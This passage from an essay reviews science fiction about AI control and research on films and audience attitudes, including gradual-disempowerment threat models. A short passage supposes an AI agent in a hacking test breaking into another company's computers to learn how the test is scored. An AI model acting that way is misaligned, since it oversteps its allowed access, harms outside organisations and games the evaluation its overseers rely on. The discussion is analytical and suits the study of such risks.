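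If AI systems do most of the work, most of the thinking and eventually the policing, people lose this influence. This can happen without any system plotting against anyone, because each company and government replaces its staff when its competitors do, and every AI may do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up like "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

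They also see a problem with the obvious remedy, state support for everyone whose job has gone. People would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They could still vote, but would have lost most of their other ways of influencing the government.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though not about fiction, explains why the protests in "Autofac" fail. Smashing a delivery is a kind of boycott, and a boycott works only against a supplier that needs its customers' money. The settlers can't strike because none of them works for the factories. They finally get a result with a heap of tungsten because raw material is the only thing the factories need from outside.

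The first half of "With Folded Hands" is even closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Underhill loses his business, and his daughter loses her music, to better competitors before anyone uses force. But one brain controls all the humanoids, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about thousands of organisations that each do what is profitable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

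A story about people losing control gradually would be difficult to tell, because it would have no computer to destroy and no villain to uncover. Forster's "The Machine Stops" comes closest, because nobody in it could say exactly when people lost control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose control so quietly. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who describe a gradual loss of control, include the pressures that make matters worse but leave out those that would make people resist. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause an upheaval before any such AI exists.

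In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, people fight a civil war over machines that don't yet rule anybody, and the war is said to have halved the population. This is one of the few cases in this fiction where a whole society sees a danger coming and acts in time, though most readers remember the destruction of the machines as a joke about progress.

Jedlička's criticism is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they reply that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion. They also believe that people can still intervene. Nearly all of the stories contain rebels, but this gives Jedlička little support. Novelists need somebody to write about, so the number of rebels in fiction is poor evidence of how many there would be in life.

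### Hatred, indifference and too much care

Many researchers complain that popular fiction warns people about the wrong thing. In a 2019 *New York Times* article, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted in part, Russell wrote that the problem is a machine that can look further ahead than people and is very good at achieving whatever objective they have given it, not Hollywood's robot that "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans". The physicist Stephen Hawking compared such a machine to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme.

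Eden (2016) concludes in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy-makers, that the risks of AI come from "indifference, *not* malevolence". He blames *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* for much of the confusion, and considers *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* subtler and more rational.

The complaint combines two separate questions, whether a machine is conscious and whether it is dangerous. Banks's Minds are conscious and mostly fond of people. The talking machine in "Autofac" says it is incapable of conceptual thought, yet the network it represents nearly ruins the settlers. The complaint does fit AM, the computer in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which is conscious and full of hatred.

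*The Terminator* fits fairly well, but its sequel fits less well because Skynet acts partly in self-defence. Eden mentions the argument that self-preservation may be a basic drive in advanced AI. In *The Matrix*, Agent Smith plainly loathes human beings, but the machines as a whole farm them for electricity, and their attitude is closer to a farmer's attitude to his cattle than to hatred. Colossus kills thousands of people without ever seeming angry with them.

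For many of the other works, the complaint is wrong. Forster's Machine and the computers on Eminiar show no feelings about anyone. A forum post, *The school of science fiction*, pairs "Autofac" with a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". Yudkowsky goes on to say that the AI can use your atoms for something else. Dick's factories are milder, since they take only minerals and not the settlers' bodies.

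Williamson's humanoids don't fit either side of Eden's contrast. They are hardly indifferent, because they watch Underhill constantly and worry about every risk he takes. They show no sign of cruelty or neglect until the surgery begins. Russell's worry about badly chosen objectives describes them much better than indifference does.

The difference between these motives matters most to people trying to defend themselves. Forbin can bargain with Colossus, at least over how many nights of privacy he needs. Nobody can bargain with Dick's factories, but someone who understands their task can use it against them. Neither method would help much against the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because there is nobody to bargain with and no single task to exploit.

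An attack needn't involve hatred. An AI agent taking a test of its hacking ability might break into another company's computers to find out how the test was scored. Such an agent would be much closer to Wiener's machine playing for points than to Skynet. It wouldn't be a governing system, because nobody's survival would depend on it. A reader who prefers the institutional interpretation could also point out that people had designed the scoring, chosen the test and failed to keep the agent inside it.

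## What counts of films and books show

Researchers who complain about Hollywood's murderous robots usually assume that films are full of them. Content analysis can test this assumption, at least in principle, whereas close reading can't, because a critic can always pick stories that suit the argument. Several people have tried content analysis on films about AI. Two of them found less doom than the films' reputation suggests, but their results depend heavily on what they counted as doom.

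### How to count stories

A researcher who chose stories to count by searching for "artificial intelligence" would miss "The Machine Stops", because nobody used the phrase in 1909. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* and asked Japanese critics and a novelist to help choose the works instead. This method can miss works that the experts don't know or have forgotten.

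The researchers then write a set of categories, try them on part of the material, revise them and apply them to the rest. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026), a guide to research methods, points out that the categories come from interpretation. It quotes the critic Siegfried Kracauer's complaint that counting is more "impressionistic" than its champions admit. One of his examples was a study that sorted radio broadcasts into "matter-of-fact", "mildly emotional" and "highly emotional", which required someone to judge where one category ended and the next began.

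To check that the categories aren't just one person's impressions, two people code the same material separately. They will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Why That Robot?* (2026), a study of why people prefer robots of certain colours for certain jobs, two coders agreed on 78 of 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.66. By chance alone, they would have agreed on about 35. With finer categories they agreed on 64, but kappa fell only to 0.60, because chance agreement is rarer when there are more categories.

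A high kappa shows that the coders apply the rules the same way, but the rules may still be bad. For example, two coders who labeled every robot a villain would agree perfectly.

### Maynard's 169 films

In May 2026 Andrew Maynard, who writes about technology and the future, published *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* in Future of Being Human. He counted 169 films in which AI is central to the plot and sorted them by the kind of future they show. The films date from 1927 to 2026 and come from 31 countries. Maynard began the count after the AI company Anthropic blamed dystopian science fiction for teaching its models to act "evil".

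| Future state | What the film shows |
|---|---|
| Dystopia | Life is much worse than today, partly because of AI, but the story is still about humans |
| Utopia | A stable world meets people's needs |
| Protopia | Life keeps improving, without ever becoming perfect |
| Continuation | The world is much as it is now, with AI added |
| Inheritance | AI takes over from humanity, and the film welcomes this |
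| Supersession | AI defeats, displaces or confines humanity, and the film treats this as a loss |
| Heterogeneous | Several different futures exist side by side |
| Agonistic | The film deliberately leaves the future unsettled |

Dystopias make up 32 per cent of the films (about 54), continuations 22 per cent and protopias 12 per cent. Maynard concludes that most films about AI are not dystopian.

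That is true by his definitions, but he treats supersession as a separate category, so a film in which machines defeat humanity may not count as a dystopia. The five states other than dystopia, continuation and protopia account for 34 per cent of the films. If half of those were supersessions, 49 per cent of all the films would depict a bleak future. *The Matrix* is hard to classify because the machines have beaten humanity and keep people in pods, which suggests supersession, but the story is about people suffering in a ruined world, which suggests dystopia.

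Maynard says his categories are subjective and that someone else might sort the films differently, although he checked how robust the results were. He built the collection with Claude Code, an AI tool he calls his "not-always-reliable research assistant", and he doesn't consider the work good enough yet for an academic journal. He has published the whole database, so anyone who disagrees with how he classified *The Matrix* can recode it.

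The share of dystopias has fallen since 1927, while protopias have become more common. Maynard was surprised by the fall, and warns that the worldwide figures don't show what happened in each country. The worldwide share could fall just because more of the films come from countries where dystopias are less common. Suppose 30 per cent of American films and 50 per cent of all others are always dystopian. If American films grow from a quarter of the total to three-quarters, the overall share of dystopias drops from 45 to 35 per cent.

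This may matter in practice, because Maynard found that American films were the least likely to be dystopian among the five countries or regions he compared. British and Japanese films were gloomier. But the 169 films came from 31 countries, an average of between five and six each, so a few films could determine how gloomy a smaller country looks.

### Villains and endings

Maynard also recorded whether each film presents AI as a risk, a benefit, neutral or complex. Dystopias tend to go with risk, and protopias and continuations with benefit. Some films are hard to label because they have more than one machine. *WALL-E*, for example, gets a single label even though it has both a lovable robot and an autopilot that keeps humanity from returning to Earth.

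Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a newsletter article, covers far more films but addresses a simpler question. Stat Significant trained a model to classify more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries by whether the film had an AI character and whether that character was a friend or an enemy. AI appears in nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films from this decade. It is a villain about half the time, and that proportion has hardly changed in seventy years. The article reports no check of the model against human coders.

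A steady share of villains is consistent with the falling share of dystopias that Maynard found, since a film can have both a dangerous machine and a happy ending. In *WarGames*, a computer nearly starts a nuclear war, but the world is unchanged at the end.

The share of films that show AI disaster depends heavily on whether averted threats are counted. Jason Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* includes an informal table of 157 films. People avert a threat from AI in 81 of them, 20 end in "full doom", and 56 have no such threat to humanity. AI therefore threatens disaster in 64 per cent of the films but causes it in only 13 per cent. The exact figures are doubtful, because the article elsewhere gives the size of the collection as 61 films. But the gap between threats and completed disasters is probably real, since audiences like to see the hero win.

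### Which stories people see and cite

Maynard points out that a dystopian blockbuster probably has far more influence than a small independent film, though a count of films treats them equally. If three of ten films were dystopian, and 50 million people saw each of those while 2 million saw each of the others, dystopias would make up 30 per cent of the films but 91 per cent of the viewings. A study of what audiences see should therefore count viewings, though counting films is right for a study of what film-makers produce.

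*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) includes only films with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb, which leaves out obscure films. The article links the live-action dystopias it covers with pessimism about technology. But it covers only nine films, presented as illustrations, so it can't supply a reliable percentage.

Researchers are also an audience for science fiction, and some mention it in their papers. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, for six spellings of "science fiction". They found 175 mentions in 83 papers. In 31 of those papers the mention was trivial, such as a volunteer's favourite kind of book. Of the remaining 52 papers, 0.9 per cent of those searched, only ten were mainly about robots or AI.

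Even relevant mentions can reflect very different degrees of influence. One paper credits the folding of space in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* as the inspiration for a new way of displaying information on a screen. Another takes its title from HAL's polite refusal to obey an astronaut, perhaps only because its authors wanted a good title. Jordan and colleagues suspect that fiction influences far more research than researchers acknowledge in their papers, but their count can't show whether it does.

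Of the 52 papers, 37 date from 2010 or later, but the researchers caution that they didn't adjust for the number of papers published each year. They also didn't measure agreement between their coders. According to their method, all the authors coded the last 68 papers, but their discussion suggests that one person did. *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018) describes a study of 1,400 papers in which coders would establish agreement before the main coding began.

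Computer scientists don't seem especially drawn to frightening examples. Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019), in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, searched for 18 famous fictional robots and found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications. Most mentions were neutral or utopian. However, the robots came from a hall of fame and a list compiled by IMDb users, which may favour well-liked ones. A search for famous robots was also unlikely to find mentions of Forster's Machine.

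### Hopes paired with fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, identifies four pairs of hopes and fears in 300 works. The pairs classify the ideas in these works rather than the works themselves. A later survey of the British public used the same hopes and fears.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
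| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil desires | Alienation: people no longer needing one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning against people |

The hope of ease and the fear of obsolescence fit most governing systems best, especially those that supply or protect people. Cave and Dihal think the difference between the two depends on whether people control the machines. In "With Folded Hands", Underhill would have ease if he could send his humanoid away and mend his own door, but he can't.

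Colossus also fits another pair, dominance and uprising, because the President wants power over his enemies and gets a machine that turns on him. Forster's city-dwellers have ease, but they also suffer from alienation because they hardly ever meet. They die because the machine they depend on wears out, which none of the four fears quite covers. Dependence makes obsolescence much more dangerous, because redundant people could still feed themselves if they had kept the skills and tools.

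This classification can't show whether fiction is more hopeful or more fearful. Cave and Dihal paired each hope with a fear, so it would have four of each even if the fears appeared ten times as often as the hopes.

### Is fiction hostile to machine control?

None of these studies counts governing systems separately. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) comes closest. It collects 565 pages of synopses for 113 films and uses a program to group passages with similar vocabulary. It names one group "rule", which consists mainly of the *Matrix* films, and another "institution", which includes *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *WarGames*. The two groups make up about 20 per cent of the text that the program could classify.

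The percentage is a share of passages, so films with long synopses count for more, and it doesn't show that a fifth of AI films are about governing systems. The program also groups films by the words in their synopses, regardless of what the machines do. It puts the *Terminator* films under "antagonist", with passages full of guns, doors and trucks, even though Skynet threatens everybody on Earth. It puts *2001* under "institution", although HAL governs only a small crew.

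Osawa and colleagues avoid some of these problems by classifying 115 fictional AI systems instead of whole works, so WALL-E and the autopilot could be separate entries. One of their four groups is "infrastructure", but its size doesn't show how common such machines are in fiction, because they chose the systems partly for variety. And a piece of infrastructure is a governing system only if people's survival depends on it.

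A useful count would record for each machine whether it is a governing system, who could change its objective, and whether the story portrays its rule favourably. Coders would disagree most about the last question. In "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin thinks rule by the Machines may be wonderful, while Stephen Byerley is horrified, so even careful coders could disagree about whether the story is favourable or hostile.

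Until somebody counts portrayals of governing systems separately, the claim that fiction is mostly hostile to machine control remains a reasonable guess. The figures for AI in general look fairly balanced, but they include robot friends and companions that don't govern anyone. Suppose that 80 out of 100 films are about individual robots, which are villains in 35 of them, and the other 20 are about governing systems, which are villains in 15. The machines would be villains in half of all the films, but in three-quarters of those about governing systems.

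Most of the counts also leave out books, where some of the kindest governing systems appear. Iain M. Banks's Minds are in novels, and Calvin's defence of the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" has so far reached far more readers than viewers. The film *I, Robot* (2004) takes its title from the book that contains that story and also has a central computer that decides to protect people by taking control of them, but the film's heroes destroy the computer.

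## What surveys show about audiences

Researchers have surveyed audiences about films with murderous computers because counting such films can't show whether they frighten viewers, amuse them or make them want a clever computer of their own. Many people think of films when they hear the words "artificial intelligence", but it is much less clear that those who watch the most science fiction are the most afraid of machines.

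### Two theories of influence

*Cultivation* is the theory that long exposure to recurring media portrayals moves people's beliefs about the world towards those portrayals. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television as a whole, and others later applied it to single genres. The theory predicts that someone who watches science fiction every night will have beliefs about the world closer to the genre's portrayals than someone who watches it once a year.

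Cultivation theory predicts that heavy viewers will come to believe what films repeatedly show about machines. By Stat Significant's count, AI characters are villains only about half the time, so the theory doesn't clearly predict whether a fan will like AI in general. It might more clearly predict a narrower belief, such as that a machine put in charge will never give up control, but only if that is what happens in most stories about governing systems.

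*Transportation* is a reader's or viewer's absorption in a story. People absorbed in a film have little attention left to question it, so the theory predicts that absorption will affect their views more than the number of hours they spend watching. Someone who was absorbed in *The Matrix* once might change their mind more than someone who has seen it six times while doing something else.

In February 2024, researchers tested both ideas by asking 1,015 American adults about copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets fit to live on, two technologies that hardly exist outside fiction. People also reported how often they watched science fiction, on a four-step scale from "less than a few times a month" to "nearly every day". Each step up was associated with 0.31 points more support for copying minds, on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.16 points more for remaking planets. Absorption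 seemed to explain nearly all of the link between watching science fiction and support for remaking planets, but hardly any of the link with support for copying minds.

The keener viewers were also more enthusiastic about the technology, even though some stories about copied minds are horrible. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copied minds imprisoned as servants. The measure of absorption is flawed, however, because the researchers asked only fairly regular viewers how immersed they felt and gave everyone else a zero. A low score could therefore mean that someone was bored or hardly ever watched.

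### Viewing and support for AI

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) provides the best survey evidence on attitudes toward AI itself, because the researchers questioned the same people twice. They interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Participants reported how often they watched "science fiction shows and movies" on a four-point scale, and how far they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scores for the question about a ban, then averaged all three answers into a score from 0 to 4.

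Science fiction viewing barely predicted the general support score. Among people with the same score in March and similar politics, education and news habits, each step up in viewing was associated with a score 0.02 points higher in the autumn, with a standard error of 0.03. The heaviest viewers, three steps above the lightest, would therefore score 0.06 points higher. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 points lower to about 0.24 points higher. These results are consistent with a small effect on general support in either direction over those six months, but not a large one.

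Brewer and colleagues found differences among the fans. Those who regularly followed technology news were more favourable to AI than those who never did, with predicted scores of 2.89 and 2.40. Fans who often talked about technology with friends or relatives were less favourable than those who never did, with scores of 1.77 and 2.65. One possible reason is that frightening machines are more interesting to talk about. But this pattern and two others like it together explained less than one per cent of the variation in people's scores, so they deserve little weight.

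The survey also asked people what the words "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or Skynet. Heavy viewers were more likely than light ones to name a fictional machine, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. People who named a fictional machine were no less supportive of AI than others. Fiction seems to have given these people an example of AI without changing their opinion of it.

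Karim Nader and colleagues used focus groups and an online questionnaire in the United States, and got the same 11 per cent when they asked for one word to describe AI. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, reports that their respondents thought most fictional portrayals were both positive and negative, and judged *Black Mirror* the most realistic (56.9 per cent). That series is mostly about people misusing gadgets, so its rating is little evidence that respondents found stories about AI seizing control realistic.

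Nader and colleagues also found that many people were mistaken about real AI. One of the review's examples is the belief that AI could replace human workers but couldn't feel emotions, though that belief now seems mostly reasonable.

### Fear of losing control

General support for AI is a poor guide to what people think about machines taking control, because someone can want the government to fund AI research and still expect people to lose control of the results. Surveys about fear have produced different findings.

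Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee analysed a representative 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans. As Pintér reports, people who rated their science fiction viewing higher on a seven-point scale were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The link was moderate and remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex and similar differences. About 26 per cent of American adults reported medium or high fear.

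This doesn't necessarily contradict Brewer and colleagues. Liang and Lee asked about fear of machines that act on their own, which is closer to the subject of *Colossus* than research funding is. They also surveyed people only once, and five years earlier. Together, the results suggest that if fiction affects beliefs, it is more likely to affect a specific fear than a general attitude, but two surveys that differ in so many ways can't establish that.

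*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey that put eight ideas about AI to a representative sample of people in Britain. Cave and Dihal had found these ideas, four hopes and four fears, in fiction and other works. In the survey, 42 per cent of people could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25 per cent thought it meant robots. The best-known ideas were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people.

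Only two of the eight ideas, a life free of work and a much longer life, excited people more than they worried them. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, worried people at least as much as they excited them. The British public seems to have been warier of dominance than the President is in *Colossus*. Because the researchers supplied the ideas, the responses don't show where people had first come across them or whether they had thought about them before.

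Few people mention an AI takeover when they answer in their own words. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, 56 of 1,936 people, or about 3 per cent, said that AI would take over or end the world. This is a low estimate of how many people fear this, since most wrote only a word or two and could easily have had worries they didn't mention.

Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, come closest to measuring worries about dependence. They asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings AI brought to mind, and sorted the answers with 92 codes. One code was for AI taking over, and two were for people getting lazy and losing their skills, which is how dependence begins in "The Machine Stops". But they merged all three with fears about privacy and jobs into a broad group called "Worrying". This group included 33 per cent of respondents in Canada and 9 per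 cent in India, but these figures don't show how many were worried about dependence.

The researchers put mentions of Skynet or the *Terminator* in a different group, "Futuristic". A person who wrote only "Skynet" would count as thinking about the future, though most people who give that answer probably don't want that future. Some respondents mentioned dependence on AI without being asked about it. One Nigerian respondent expected most people to depend on AI within a few decades, and thought it would make life easier but eliminate jobs.

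Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked more directly about fear of an AI takeover. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most of the 402 Americans they surveyed disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". The article appeared in March 2026, but the answers date from June 2023, so they can't show how many people have this fear now. The researchers had also asked about half of the participants to chat with a friendly program for at least ten minutes beforehand, which may have made a takeover seem less likely.

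Even people who believe in a danger may not act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to get involved. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. People may feel that they can do nothing about extinction, so the result doesn't show that they think it unlikely.

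### Easier to imagine the worst

All these surveys test for an effect on what people believe or support. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) suggests that science fiction may instead affect what people can imagine. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, half of them in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None was studying science or technology, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The students described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, neither of which they had to consider likely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected.

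The students easily came up with bad futures, and about a third used a film as shorthand, trusting the interviewer to fill in the rest. One just said, "Like the Matrix!" Another described a world in flames and a war with robots, who might end up ruling as dictators, and added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know.

Participants' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. They mentioned better healthcare, safer countries and robots that do the washing-up. They thought of hardly any films, and one of the few was *Elysium*, in which only the rich, who live on a space station, enjoy the good future. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference between the good and bad futures the "AI futures imagination gap". They point out that the bad futures changed the whole of society, whereas the good ones usually resembled the present with better appliances.

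Ease was by far the most common theme in the students' good futures, with robots serving people and doing the chores. But one student feared a similar arrangement, in which robots would do everything and people would sit at home feeling useless, as in *WALL-E*. Others feared uprisings and machine dictatorships, and several thought the films raised serious questions about control and dependence, even if the plots were silly.

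Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic and only six thought it entirely unrealistic, while most believed that it exaggerates real problems. They usually put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more hopeful about AI in reaction to the films' gloominess. A questionnaire about fear might have recorded little in this group, even though 50 of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked.

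Students also knew the plots without having seen the films. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it", one said. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them at all, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. One student estimated that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control, a much higher share than counts of films suggest. Students probably judge robot films in general by a few famous ones.

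If people pick up the plot of *The Terminator* from jokes and conversation, a survey that compares viewers with non-viewers will understate the film's effect, because the non-viewers have had some of the same exposure. People who have seen no films about AI are also scarce. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 American poll in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of the AI films on a list.

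ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds of interviews. In 2021–22 some students had encountered nothing more advanced than Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. By 2024–25 many had used AI themselves, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new programs made the films look exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so well.

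The gap is convincing, at least for these students, but its cause is less certain. Disaster may be easier to describe than contentment on any subject, because something happens in it. One student made a similar point, that a world where everyone is satisfied offers less drama. Researchers could test this by asking similar students about the best and worst futures for a subject with fewer famous films, such as farming. If the gap were just as wide, science fiction probably would not be its main cause.

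Vicsek and Pinter also worry about the political consequences. People who can't picture a good future with AI may not work towards one, and they may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Both are plausible, but the study interviewed students and did not observe how they acted as citizens. As a remedy, Vicsek and Pinter propose backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

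### Why fans might differ anyway

Pintér's review of English-language research up to 2025 supports the mixed picture. It concludes that science fiction gives people shared references for thinking about AI, but that its effect on them varies with the news they follow, the people they talk to and the culture they live in. The review is not a fully independent check on the imagination gap, because Pintér also co-wrote the interview study and wrote the review as background for it. The review finds few experiments and no studies of long-term effects.

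The main difficulty in using surveys, rather than experiments, to measure the effect of films is that people choose what they watch. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 people are anxious about machines, and that films have no effect on anybody. If 60 per cent of the anxious people and 30 per cent of the rest like science fiction, there will be 390 fans. Of these, 180 (46 per cent) will be anxious, compared with 20 per cent of non-fans. A survey would find this 26-point gap even though films had no effect.

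Self-selection can also hide an effect. If people who love technology are drawn to science fiction, and the films then make them somewhat more nervous, they may end up about as nervous as everyone else. The survey would show no link, even though the films had changed many viewers' minds.

Brewer and colleagues interviewed the same people twice, six months apart, which let them account for what each person thought at the start. But most respondents had been watching films for decades before the first interview. If *The Terminator* frightened a man in 1984, his fear was already part of his first answer. Only a change between the two interviews could count as an effect, even though cultivation is supposed to take years.

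People are also bad at remembering what they watch. Few could say how many science fiction programmes they saw last March, or whether a superhero film counts. Random errors in their answers make the link between viewing and fear look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is *r*, and a share *q* of the variation in answers about viewing reflects real differences, the correlation in a survey will be about *r*√*q*. For example, if *r* is 0.20 and *q* is 0.5, the survey correlation will be about 0.14. A single question about "science fiction" also doesn't distinguish devoted viewers of *Star Trek*, which has plenty of helpful machines, from devoted viewers of *The Terminator*.

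People also learn about AI from sources other than films. When Kelley and colleagues asked people in 2019 where they learned about AI, 40 per cent said films or television shows, 45 per cent said social media and 42 per cent said television reports. Only 13 per cent mentioned using products that contained AI, a figure that is surely out of date. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, following technology news predicted support for AI, which was about 0.3 of a point higher among those who followed it most than among those who followed it least. Watching science fiction didn't predict support.

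Researchers sometimes blame fiction when other explanations are available. Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca found that Italians born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people, and attributed this partly to gloomy programmes such as *Black Mirror* and *Westworld*. That may be right, but the younger group also had most of their working lives ahead of them, which is a good reason to worry about automation whatever they watch.

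The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger, whose work Pintér discusses, thinks that scientists can blame science fiction films for public nervousness about a new technology and so avoid discussing whether the public has a point. She and Emma Hughes listened to 20 British discussion groups talk about stem cells, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. People often brought up science fiction, but many were joking or using a film to quickly explain a view they already held.

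## What experiments show about audiences

Assigning films at random lets researchers separate a film's effect from the kind of person who chooses to watch it, which is hard to do with a survey. Suppose they toss a coin to decide whether each person watches *Colossus: The Forbin Project* or a comedy. About half of the anxious people will end up in each group, whatever films they normally like. If the *Colossus* group then gives more fearful answers, and the gap is bigger than chance would produce, the film caused it.

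When an experiment has 500 people in each group and about half of them agree with a statement, chance alone will often separate the groups by a few percentage points, but by more than 6 points only about one time in twenty. An experiment of this size can rule out a big effect but may miss a small one.

Random assignment cannot undo the influence of films that people have already seen. An experiment therefore measures only the effect of one more film, which may be very small even if the first dozen had a large effect.

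### The words "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their critics say the phrase frightens the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested this in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she describes on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva. One question asked how people felt about letting machines choose targets, using dry military language about weapons for half the sample and the phrase "lethal robots" for the other half. A second question compared "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots" in the same way.

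The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons in either case, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and most supported a campaign for a ban whatever its name. Carpenter concluded that people fear the machines, not the label. That is the simplest explanation, but a machine that picks its own targets may have reminded both groups of the *Terminator* films, in which case the label would have added nothing.

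Carpenter and Kevin Young later tested the films' influence more directly in a 2018 article, "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No". As they explain on Good Authority, a political science website, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards.

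Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and even more opposed if they answered the film questions first.

The fans' greater opposition is only a correlation, because the experiment did not control which films people had seen over their lives. The reminder's extra effect on fans is an experimental result, but it may be based on few people. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents were devoted fans, with 50 in each half of the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 points between the two groups of fans. And if the reminder raised opposition by 20 points among fans and affected nobody else, opposition in the whole sample would rise by only 2 points, too little for the main comparison to detect.

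When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. This is fairly good evidence against the charge of scaremongering, although people don't always know where their fears come from.

In Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Michael Horowitz replies to Carpenter that his own experiments found public opposition to autonomous weapons to be "contextual". *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which reports an experiment in several countries, warns that the American experiments often featured attacks on terrorists, which may have increased approval of the weapons. A weapon's purpose seems to affect opinion more than whether it is called a killer robot.

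### Two weeks after a friendly robot

The film *Robot and Frank* (2012) presents a misaligned objective in a charming way. An ageing jewel thief with a failing memory gets a robot to look after him. The robot's objective is to keep him healthy, and it goes along with his burglaries because planning them is good for his mind.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either this film or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing. They then answered questions about robots that care for old people, and answered them again online about 16 days later.

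People who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what robots like the one in the film were for than people who had not, by a full point on a five-point scale. After two weeks, the difference was still 0.97 points. Their willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless describe the film's influence as favourable, because they found an indirect path from the film to acceptance. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more feeling that such robots fitted the student's own life and principles, and each point of that went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. Multiplying the steps gives the size of the path:

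1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

Assigning the films by coin toss supports only the first step. Students who already liked robots may have felt closer to them and been more willing to use them for that same reason, whichever film they saw. The effect through this path is larger than the overall effect of 0.16, so if it is real, the film must also have put some students off in another way. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot can also give people a reason to dislike it.

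Even the clarity result is less impressive than it looks, because one item asked whether students could name chores that a robot might do for an old person, and half of them had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot do such chores. The experiment was also very small, with fewer than 30 people in each group. If the true effect on willingness is 0.16 points, researchers would need more than 500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

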